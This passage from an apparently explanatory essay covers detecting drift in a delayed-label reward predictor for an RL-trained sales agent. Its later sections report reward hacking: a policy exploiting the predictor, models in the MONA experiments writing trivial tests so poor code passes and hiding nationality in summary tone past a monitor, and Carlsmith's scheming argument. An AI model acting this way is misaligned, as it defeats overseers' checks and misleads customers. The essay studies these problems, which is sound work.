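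The gambler's money is also a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed outcomes at a rate of 25% divided by their probability at 30%. It is an *e-value*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

If the true rate is 25%, the money tends to grow. The average growth of its logarithm per label is

D = p₁ · log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

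where p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ the true one. This is the information that each label provides against f. The average number of labels before the alarm is roughly

log(1/α) / D

For rates of 30% and 25%, D is about 0.0062. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 490 labels on average.

The number of labels needed varies widely around the average. By my approximation, half of the alarms come within about 380 labels and four fifths within about 700, but roughly one in ten takes more than 1,000. The fixed test reaches 80% power at 520 labels, so being able to check at any time means needing more labels for the same power. However, it also allows large errors to be detected sooner. If the true rate is 20%, the same bets reach $20 after about 160 labels on average, while a company using the fixed test would still have to wait for all 520.

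The test may miss small errors. If the true rate is 27.5%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the gambler's money has almost no tendency to grow, and the alarm may never go off. To detect smaller errors, the company could split the $1 among several gamblers with different beliefs. If two gamblers start with 50 cents each, either one has to multiply its stake by 40 instead of 20 to reach the threshold alone. This takes only about 23% more labels, because the number of labels needed grows with the natural logarithm of that multiple, which rises from 3.0 to 3.7.

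The game is fair only if f's prediction remains correct given all the outcomes so far. Correlated conversations violate this condition because a signature from one department of a client company makes signatures from its other departments more likely. Auditing one conversation per company largely avoids the problem, but events that affect all companies can still correlate the outcomes.

### CUSUM

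The gambler is also slow to detect drift that starts late. While f is accurate, the bets usually lose money, and after 1,000 labels a typical gambler has less than a fifth of a cent. If f then becomes 5 points too high, the gambler needs about 1,500 more labels to reach $20, three times as many as if f had been 5 points too high from the start.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, solves this by never letting the total fall below its starting point. In logarithms, the rule is

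S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log of the latest factor)

In the example, each signature lowers the sum by 0.18, each missing one raises it by 0.07, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The past can't count in f's favour for long. But a sum that keeps restarting will eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the company has to choose how often it can tolerate that. The approximate figures for predicted and true rates of 30% and 25% are:

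| Threshold h | Average labels between false alarms | Average labels to detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 350 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 660 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about three times rarer and delays detection by about 160 labels. This is worthwhile if labels are plentiful. A company that audits 500 conversations a quarter would get a false alarm only about every year and a half even at the lowest threshold, so a higher one would mostly delay detection.

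*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM that adapts its threshold to the data, but users still have to choose in advance how large a miscalibration they want to detect.

### Monitors that look for any change

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) avoids this choice with a method called PITMonitor. For each outcome, PITMonitor calculates where the result fell within the predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1, and ranks that number among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If recent results cluster at certain ranks, PITMonitor bets that the clustering will continue, and it raises an alarm once the initial stake has grown 20-fold. Because drift could start at any label, it divides the stake among bets that start at each one.

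Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated series for each of three kinds of change. Each series had 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after it. He compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors, of which ADWIN did best.

| Change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and everywhere | 77 outcomes | 27 |
| Gradual and everywhere | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, then spreading | 1,919 | 115 |

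PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of the series and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN raised false alarms in 0.9% of the series and was faster every time. However, that 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 outcomes, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit on false alarms holds for any length of time. Four of the other detectors, with their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the series.

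The sales company can't expect to detect drift in as few as 77 labels. Farran's outcomes were numbers that the model predicted very accurately, so each one carried far more information than a customer's yes or no. Errors that start in a few kinds of episode and then spread, as when a policy gradually learns to use the long free trial, also resemble the slowest of the three cases.

PITMonitor has two other limitations for checking a reward. Because it spreads its dollar over all starting dates, late bets get very little. A bet that begins after 1,000 labels would have to grow 20-million-fold to set off the alarm on its own, though bets that begin around the same time also contribute. PITMonitor also detects only changes, so it raises no alarm if f is 10 points too high from the first audited conversation onwards. The company therefore needs to compare predictions with outcomes separately,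 for example with the original betting game.

### Adding unlabelled episodes

Most rewarded episodes are never audited, but each already has a prediction. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the prediction-powered estimate, which uses a few labels to correct predictions for many unlabelled cases. At each step, the monitor received 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model guessed the missing labels.

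In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came around step 500 with labelled and unlabelled cases together, and around step 530 with labelled cases alone. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came around step 760 with both kinds of cases and around step 800 with labelled cases alone. Adding unlabelled cases thus shortened the delay by about 12% in the first experiment and 20% in the second.

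The benefit depends on how good the second model is. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. A sales company would need a second model that predicts well who will sign, and it would presumably already use such a model as f. The delays also depend on a generous total false-alarm allowance of 25%. By the log(1/α) rule, an allowance of 5% would require about twice as many labels.

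Monitoring without labels works less well. A monitor that used only unlabelled images raised no alarm during Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiment. A model's confidence is also a poor check on its accuracy, as in the earlier credit card example. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a popular method of estimating performance from confidence typically gives overestimates when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

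### A surgical risk model during the pandemic

The date of a change is known in simulations but not in real monitoring. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied a form of CUSUM to past hospital records to monitor a model that predicted which patients would have nausea or vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and then froze it. They used the first 200 patients to set up the CUSUM chart, then monitored from mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

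The chart began to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came in late 2020. If the model really began to fail in May, detection took about half a year, even though the researchers treated every outcome as known immediately. One reason for the delay is that the whole dataset had only 2,434 patients. The researchers list several plausible causes of the change, including a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The alarm can't be used to tell these causes apart, and with a 20% allowance for false alarms, it could also be false.

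Feng and colleagues also simulated a model that kept learning from new data. After a large change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small one, the alarm went off in fewer than half the runs, because retraining often repaired the model first. This is mostly good news for a medical model, but repairing a reward predictor helps future training without undoing the updates the policy has already received from the faulty version.

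Label delay adds to all these figures. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector that caught drift with immediate labels raised no alarm within the simulated period when labels were a month late.

### What no alarm means

Banks have used a weak test of this kind since the 1990s. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares its daily trading results with its own risk forecasts. Losses should exceed the forecast on only 1% of days, so a correct model has on average 2.5 of these exceptions in 250 trading days. The committee's current rules place up to 4 exceptions in a green zone, 5 to 9 in an amber zone, and 10 or more in a red zone. A green result does not increase the bank's capital requirement, while a red result raises the multiplier used to calculate that requirement from 1.5 to 2.

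If the days are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of each result:

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

If a bank's losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of a green result. A test at the 5% significance level would need about 800 trading days, more than three years, to detect that error with 80% power. Exceptions are again too few, since even the faulty model produces only five a year on average.

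The next table gives the number of labels needed for the original fixed test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The last two columns assume 20 conversations per client company.

| Predicted rate | Overprediction | Independent outcomes | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 130 | 380 | 870 |
| 30% | 5 points | 520 | 1,510 | 3,480 |
| 30% | 2 points | 3,250 | 9,410 | 21,700 |
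| 30% | 1 point | 13,000 | 37,700 | 87,000 |
| 10% | 5 points | 220 | 650 | 1,490 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,390 | 4,030 | 9,320 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 2,450 | 7,100 | 16,400 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 15,300 | 44,400 | 103,000 |

Suppose the company thinks f is equally likely to be accurate or 5 points too high, and a test with 520 independent labels gives no alarm. An accurate f would produce this result 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time, so the chance that f is faulty falls from 50% to 17%. With 100 labels, a faulty f would produce no alarm about 70% of the time, so the chance falls only to 43%. The company would report "no significant drift" in both cases, even though it learned very little from the smaller test.

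A confidence interval is more informative than the absence of an alarm. If 29% of 520 audited customers sign when f predicts 30%, the 95% interval for f's average error runs from about 3 points too low to 5 points too high. The company can then decide whether an error of 5 points would be acceptable. The interval covers only the average error, so f could still be 20 points too high for conversations with a free trial and slightly too low for the rest.

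## The time between training on a wrong predictor and finding out

Suppose the sales agent's true signing rate falls from 30% to 25% on 1 January, but f keeps predicting 30%. The company audits 10 conversations a day and continues to train the policy on f's predictions. The first label for a conversation after the fall matures on 1 April. A fixed test needs 520 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point error, and the 520th arrives on 23 May.

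The *exposure time* is the time during which a company trains a policy on a faulty predictor before it finds out and responds. It has three parts:

exposure time = L + n/r + a

The exposure time is L + n/r + a, where L is the outcome delay, n is the number of labels the test needs, r is the number of conversations audited per day, and a is the time the company takes to act on an alarm. If L is 90 days, n is 520 and r is 10, the exposure time is 142 days even if the company acts immediately. A company that releases a newly trained policy every fortnight would train about ten policies on the faulty predictor in that time. If it audits 20 conversations per client company, and outcomes within each client company have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1,510 labels. The exposure time is then 241 days, or about 17 releases.

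| Audited conversations per day | Exposure time, independent outcomes | Exposure time, correlated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 days | 392 days |
| 10 | 142 days | 241 days |
| 20 | 116 days | 166 days |
| 50 | 100 days | 120 days |
| 100 | 95 days | 105 days |

Auditing more conversations shortens only the second part. If outcomes are independent, going from 10 audits a day to 100 cuts the exposure time by a third, but no number of audits can bring it below 90 days.

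Small errors can do more damage than large ones because they take longer to detect. Suppose the agent has 100 conversations a day, 10 of them audited, and the signing rate falls while f's prediction stays at 30%. A 10-point fall goes undetected for 103 days and results in about 1,030 lost contracts. A 5-point fall goes undetected for 142 days and results in 710. A 1-point fall goes undetected for almost four years and results in about 1,390.

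Frequent releases also leave fewer labels for each release. At 10 audits a day, each fortnightly release gets only 140 labels, enough to catch an error of about 10 points. To reach 520, the company must pool nearly four releases, and if only the newest exploits a mistake in f, the pooled average will understate that release's error.

### When the situation changes faster than the labels arrive

Whether 90 days is a long delay depends on how quickly the situation changes. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, express this as a ratio:

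ρ = Δ / W

The ratio ρ = Δ/W compares the label delay, Δ, with the time a change takes from start to finish, W. When ρ is well below 1, a label arrives while the situation it describes still largely holds, but when ρ is above 1, that situation has ended before the label arrives.

The sales company's ratio ρ depends on what is changing. If the market shifts gradually over a year, ρ is about 0.25, and 90-day labels are still useful. If a new policy replaces the old one every two weeks, ρ is 6.4. Within a two-day training run, it is 45. A label can therefore be recent enough to show how customers are changing but far too old to show what the current policy does.

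Awad and Sengar tested 15 classifiers on six artificial data streams of 100,000 cases, each with one change in the middle. Labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases late. They scored each classifier by the geometric mean of the shares of positive and negative cases it classified correctly. Scores generally fell as the delay grew.

These results are stronger evidence that the delay matters than that the ratio ρ does. The change took 10,000 cases in three streams and was instantaneous in the other three, so for the same delay, ρ was thousands of times larger in the streams with instantaneous changes. But Awad and Sengar found no clear difference between sudden and gradual changes.

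In their six real datasets, the number of changes was also a poor guide to how much late labels hurt. With labels late by 1% of the stream, several methods lost more than half their score on forest data with 45 detected changes, but the same delay had almost no effect on insect data with 74. On electricity prices, most of the loss came with the shortest delay, about 45 cases, probably because prices follow a daily cycle of 48 readings. The harm seems to depend on whether a change alters which cases lead to which outcomes. If a policy changes how it greets customers every fortnight, for example, old labels may still describe it well.

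### Warnings before the labels mature

#### Partial outcomes

Some customers sign within days, so the company can compare early signatures with the number it expected. If f is right and 63% of signatures arrive within 30 days, 19% of customers should have signed by day 30. If the true 90-day rate is 25%, only 16% will have signed by then.

This gap is smaller than the 5 points at day 90, so detecting it takes about 950 conversations instead of 520. At 10 audits a day, the alarm comes after 30 + 95 = 125 days, only 17 days sooner. At 100 audits a day, it comes after about 40 days instead of 95. For signatures already in the company's records, such a large sample may cost little.

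As with the earlier corrections for delay, the method fails if the policy changes how quickly customers sign.

#### Changes in the conversations

The company has the text of each conversation immediately, so it can count how often the agent offers a long free trial, or train a classifier to tell this week's conversations from old ones. If the classifier does better than chance on conversations it was not trained on, the conversations have changed. A rise in long free trial offers from 0.2% to 4% of conversations would show up within a day or two, because 100 conversations would then contain about four offers instead of usually none.

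But training is meant to change the conversations, so such a monitor may raise an alarm at every release, whether the change is good or bad. It is more useful for deciding what to audit. Suppose the company starts auditing all four free-trial conversations each day as soon as it notices them. If f predicts 60% for these and the true rate is 25%, about 12 labels are enough to detect the error, and the exposure time is about 93 days.

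#### Estimated errors

A second model can estimate how wrong f is likely to be on each episode. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the first model's errors.
2. Use other labelled cases to choose a threshold above which the estimated error usually means that the true error is large.
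3. Count how many new cases exceed the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when their share has risen by more than chance and a chosen tolerance allow.

The second model only has to roughly separate the main model's large errors from its small ones. In tests on four datasets, Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the training data so that the main model would do poorly on them, then gradually made those groups more common. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the method still caught 83% of the harmful changes that the same test would have found with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false.

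They also trained models to predict incomes in one US state in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 cases after they began. About 2% of its alarms were false. For the sales agent, 430 conversations would take four or five days.

The sales company has two reasons to expect worse results. The second model needs labelled examples of the cases f predicts badly, and the old data contain hardly any long free trials. Also, when f predicts 30%, its error is either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on whether the customer signs. A model trained to predict the size of the error therefore learns mostly which outcomes are uncertain, and much less about whether 30% is the right prediction.

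#### Consistency checks

The company can also check whether f's predictions are consistent with each other. If f can answer several questions about a conversation, its probability of a contract within 30 days should never exceed its probability of one within 90 days. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

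A related check is to edit a conversation and see how the prediction changes. If adding one sentence about a start date raises it from 17.5% to 80%, somebody should ask whether mentioning a date could persuade that many customers. This could expose a weakness before the policy learns to exploit it, but only if someone thinks of the right edit. Neither check would catch a predictor that gives 30% to every conversation.

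#### The change that none of these monitors can detect

When a competitor's price cut lowers the signing rate, as in the earlier example, the agent's conversations may contain no sign of it. In that case, neither the estimated errors nor the consistency of f changes. More generally, if the distribution of conversations hasn't changed, any alarm based only on the conversations is equally likely to go off whether or not their relation to outcomes has changed.

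*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit: nobody can confidently verify the later accuracy of systems that get labels only at the start. The sales company would learn of the price cut from early signatures after a few weeks, while a salesperson who reads the news might notice it the same day.

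### Limiting the damage and undoing it

#### Holding the policy back

The company could release a new policy only after the previous one has passed its audit. At 142 days per audit, this means two or three releases a year instead of 26. It could also keep its fortnightly releases but limit how much each new policy differs from one that has already passed.

Limiting how far each release diverges from the previous one still allows large drift over several releases. If each release goes as far as the earlier divergence penalty allows with β = 0.10, the share of conversations with a long free trial rises from 0.2% to 4% in the first release. If the penalty then measures divergence from the previous release, the share reaches 45% in the second release and 94% in the third. The three releases take six weeks, ending long before the first label matures. If the penalty always measures divergence from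 the last audited policy instead, the share stays at 4%, and the signing rate falls by only 0.2 points.

The cost is that good changes have to wait for the audit too.

#### Rolling back

If the company has stored earlier versions of the policy, it can restore one almost immediately, but choosing which one is difficult. On 23 May, the company has mature labels only for conversations that ended by 22 February. If the policy learned to exploit f in January, the last good version dates from December, and restoring it discards every real improvement since then.

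A rollback doesn't help if the market caused the fall, because the old policy would be used in the same market. To tell whether the market or the new policy is responsible, the company can keep assigning a random 5% of customers to the last audited policy. If the signing rate among those customers has fallen as well, the new policy is probably not the main cause. The drawback is that those customers miss any improvements in the new policy. A rollback also can't withdraw the free trials or false claims that customers have already received.

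#### Retraining the predictor

Retraining takes computing power, staff time and a new round of tests, so it isn't worthwhile after every change. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) looks for the schedule with the lowest combined cost of retraining and wrong predictions. Its method uses the past performance of a few models to forecast how well the current model and a retrained one would do, including the uncertainty, and retrains only if doing so lowers the forecast cost.

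The table compares it with ADWIN on electricity data. Here, ADWIN triggers retraining whenever it detects a change. A retraining cost of 1 equals the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

| Method | Retrainings at a cost of 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at a cost of 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Regol and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
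| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both costs, which was too often when retraining was expensive and too rarely when it was cheap.

Regol and colleagues assume that each period's labels arrive with its data. If labels arrive 90 days late, a company that retrains too soon after a change pays for a new predictor that makes the same mistake as the old one. In the backtesting example, where the price was cut on 1 June, a predictor retrained on 1 July would have no training data from after the cut, and one retrained on 1 September would have only three days of it.

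Other systems avoid this because their labels are immediate. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to solve mathematical problems, and a program checks each final answer. Their reward model estimates from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. This depends on which policy completes the solution, so they update the reward model throughout training on the current policy's attempts. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 36.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with this reward model and 33.5% with only the final-answer check. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the reward model's design. The sales company couldn't use this method because a two-day training run ends before any of the company's labels mature.

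#### What the policy has already learned

Retraining the predictor f doesn't change the policy's parameters. If the policy offers a free trial in 98% of conversations, it will do so just as often the day after the company replaces f. Further training with the new predictor can reverse this, but progress may be slow at first. At a 98% rate, all four attempts in a GRPO group include a free trial 92% of the time, and in those groups the algorithm can't directly compare attempts with and without a trial.

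It is safer to roll the policy back, retrain the predictor, and train the policy again. This requires another training run and the conversations for it. The wait for ground truth also starts over, because the new predictor has its own mistakes and there are no mature labels yet from the policy that will exploit them.

#### Re-scoring old episodes

The company could reuse its stored conversations by giving them new rewards from the retrained predictor. Awad and Sengar tested a related idea, in which cases wait in a queue for their labels and the classifier predicts them again as labels for earlier cases arrive. This raised the scores of the methods they compared by about 0.10 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the artificial streams with the longest delay. On real data, the gain reached 0.25 for the forest dataset but was close to zero where the delay had done no harm, and a few predictions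 got worse.

The last repeat came no more than 100 labels before the case's own label, so the better prediction arrived almost as late as the real outcome. Such a prediction is useful for a decision that is still open, such as whether to call the customer again. But by then the reward has already changed the policy, and to benefit from the new score the company has to restore an old policy and repeat the updates. The stored conversations also come from other policies, so their rewards need the off-policy corrections described earlier, with the same limits. For any conversation more than 90 days old, the company can use the real outcome instead of a new prediction.

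### Waiting for the real outcome

A company that rewards its policy only with real outcomes has no reward predictor that could be wrong. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language models this way to forecast events. Every evening at 20:00, the system gives the model about 500 questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts per question, and the system stores them with all the steps that led to them. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates a reward from the Brier score, and updates the model with GRPO.

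Han, Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on other kinds of questions, such as price predictions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But the models could read betting odds and prediction markets, so part of the improvement may come from learning to look up other people's forecasts.

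The system dropped an average of 35.65% of questions because they had no answer in time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and for others the source had not yet published a result. If events with late answers differ from the rest, the model learns less about them. Han, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes usable outcomes and leave longer delays to future work.

Waiting for real outcomes is less practical when the delay is longer. Eight rounds of training took eight days with next-day answers, but would take about two years with 90-day contracts. The sales company could instead start a new batch every day and update the policy on the batch from 90 days earlier. After the first 90 days, it would have an update every day. These updates would avoid the predictor's errors, but each would use conversations from a policy that was 90 updates old.

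### Should outcomes feed back into the reward?

The responses so far assume that the company should use late outcomes to improve the reward. This clearly helps in the example of the agent that falsely claims its software works with the customer's accounting system. After 90 days, the labels show that delighted customers often don't sign, and a retrained f stops rewarding the lie.

But the same process can reward actions that nobody has approved. Suppose the agent occasionally persuades a customer's junior staff to install the software before their managers have agreed to buy it. By day 60 the staff depend on it, and the managers reluctantly sign. The first version of f had no examples of this tactic in its training data and gives it no special reward. The retrained version learns that early installation predicts a contract, so the next policy uses the tactic far more often. The outcome labels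 are all correct, but the company objects to how the agent won the contracts.

#### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping observed outcomes out of this part of the reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all later rewards in the episode. MONA trains each action only on

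immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a high reward for a later one in a way the developers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so that poor code would pass. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not affect training on the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

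In another experiment, the model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data made nationality useful for the decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality detected almost none of this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

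A variation on this experiment comes closest to using an outcome predictor. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval of the summary with the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-making model. The hints about nationality came back even though that copy was frozen, because they still led to better-scoring decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

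It is doubtful that even a frozen f meets this standard. It resembles an overseer's forecast in that it doesn't observe what the current policy's customers do after the conversation. But it learned from what made past customers sign, not from what people consider a good way to sell. Retraining f on the policy's own outcomes moves it further from MONA, because the consequences of one policy's actions then determine the next policy's rewards.

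#### Goals within and beyond the episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) draws a related distinction between within-episode goals, which concern results during an episode, and beyond-episode goals, which concern results after it. An episode is the period over which training directly rewards or penalizes the results of a model's actions, and it may extend past the model's last action. Carlsmith is interested in beyond-episode goals because a model that has one may have a reason to behave well in training just to gain influence later.

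For the sales agent, the length of this period depends on the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | Effect of what the customer does after the conversation |
|---|---|
| Frozen f | None |
| f retrained every quarter | Changes the rewards of later policies |
| Real 90-day outcome | Changes the update for that conversation |

Retraining the predictor f is the intermediate case. No single update compares two attempts by what their customers did later, but over several quarters training favours conversations that resemble those with good long-run results, as the early installations show.

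This doesn't determine what the policy will come to pursue. A policy that has learned which phrases f scores highly and a policy that aims to get customers to sign could behave identically and earn the same rewards. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that a model trained in short episodes on actions that seem to serve a long-term goal might adopt that goal. If so, even a frozen predictor of 90-day contracts could produce a policy that pursues outcomes beyond the conversation. Withholding outcomes removes one source of pressure towards such goals, but doesn't rule them out.

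#### The case for using outcomes

The main argument against relying on foresight is that overseers can be wrong or misled. The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop learned to lie when customers rated it immediately, and collecting feedback after a simulated outcome largely solved this. Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading someone in a single answer is a separate problem that MONA doesn't address and that requires better oversight. They prefer better oversight to outcome-based feedback because they expect single-step failures to be easier to detect. That is a practical judgement, and such failures can still harm customers, for example by leading someone to buy the wrong television.

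MONA may also perform worse, because a policy can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in a 2016 game of Go that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar's team wrote in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first. They also cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model could still learn to plan ahead by itself.

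The experiments are also small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. In a third experiment, a simple simulated robot pushed blocks on a grid. MONA's policy did this properly when the overseer's foresight was good. When the foresight was very noisy, training had to include some later rewards for the policy to succeed, but it could include a moderate amount without causing reward hacking.

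An overseer who never sees outcomes also can't discover that a competitor has halved its price. The company could therefore use late labels to audit f without automatically retraining it on them. If the audit found an unexpectedly successful tactic, such as early installation, people would read the conversations and decide whether to reward it. This would be slower than automatic retraining and would work only for tactics reviewers notice and understand. Outcomes would still influence the reward, because reviewers would tend to keep predictors that had led to more contracts, but the influence would come through a few human decisions each quarter instead of through every label.
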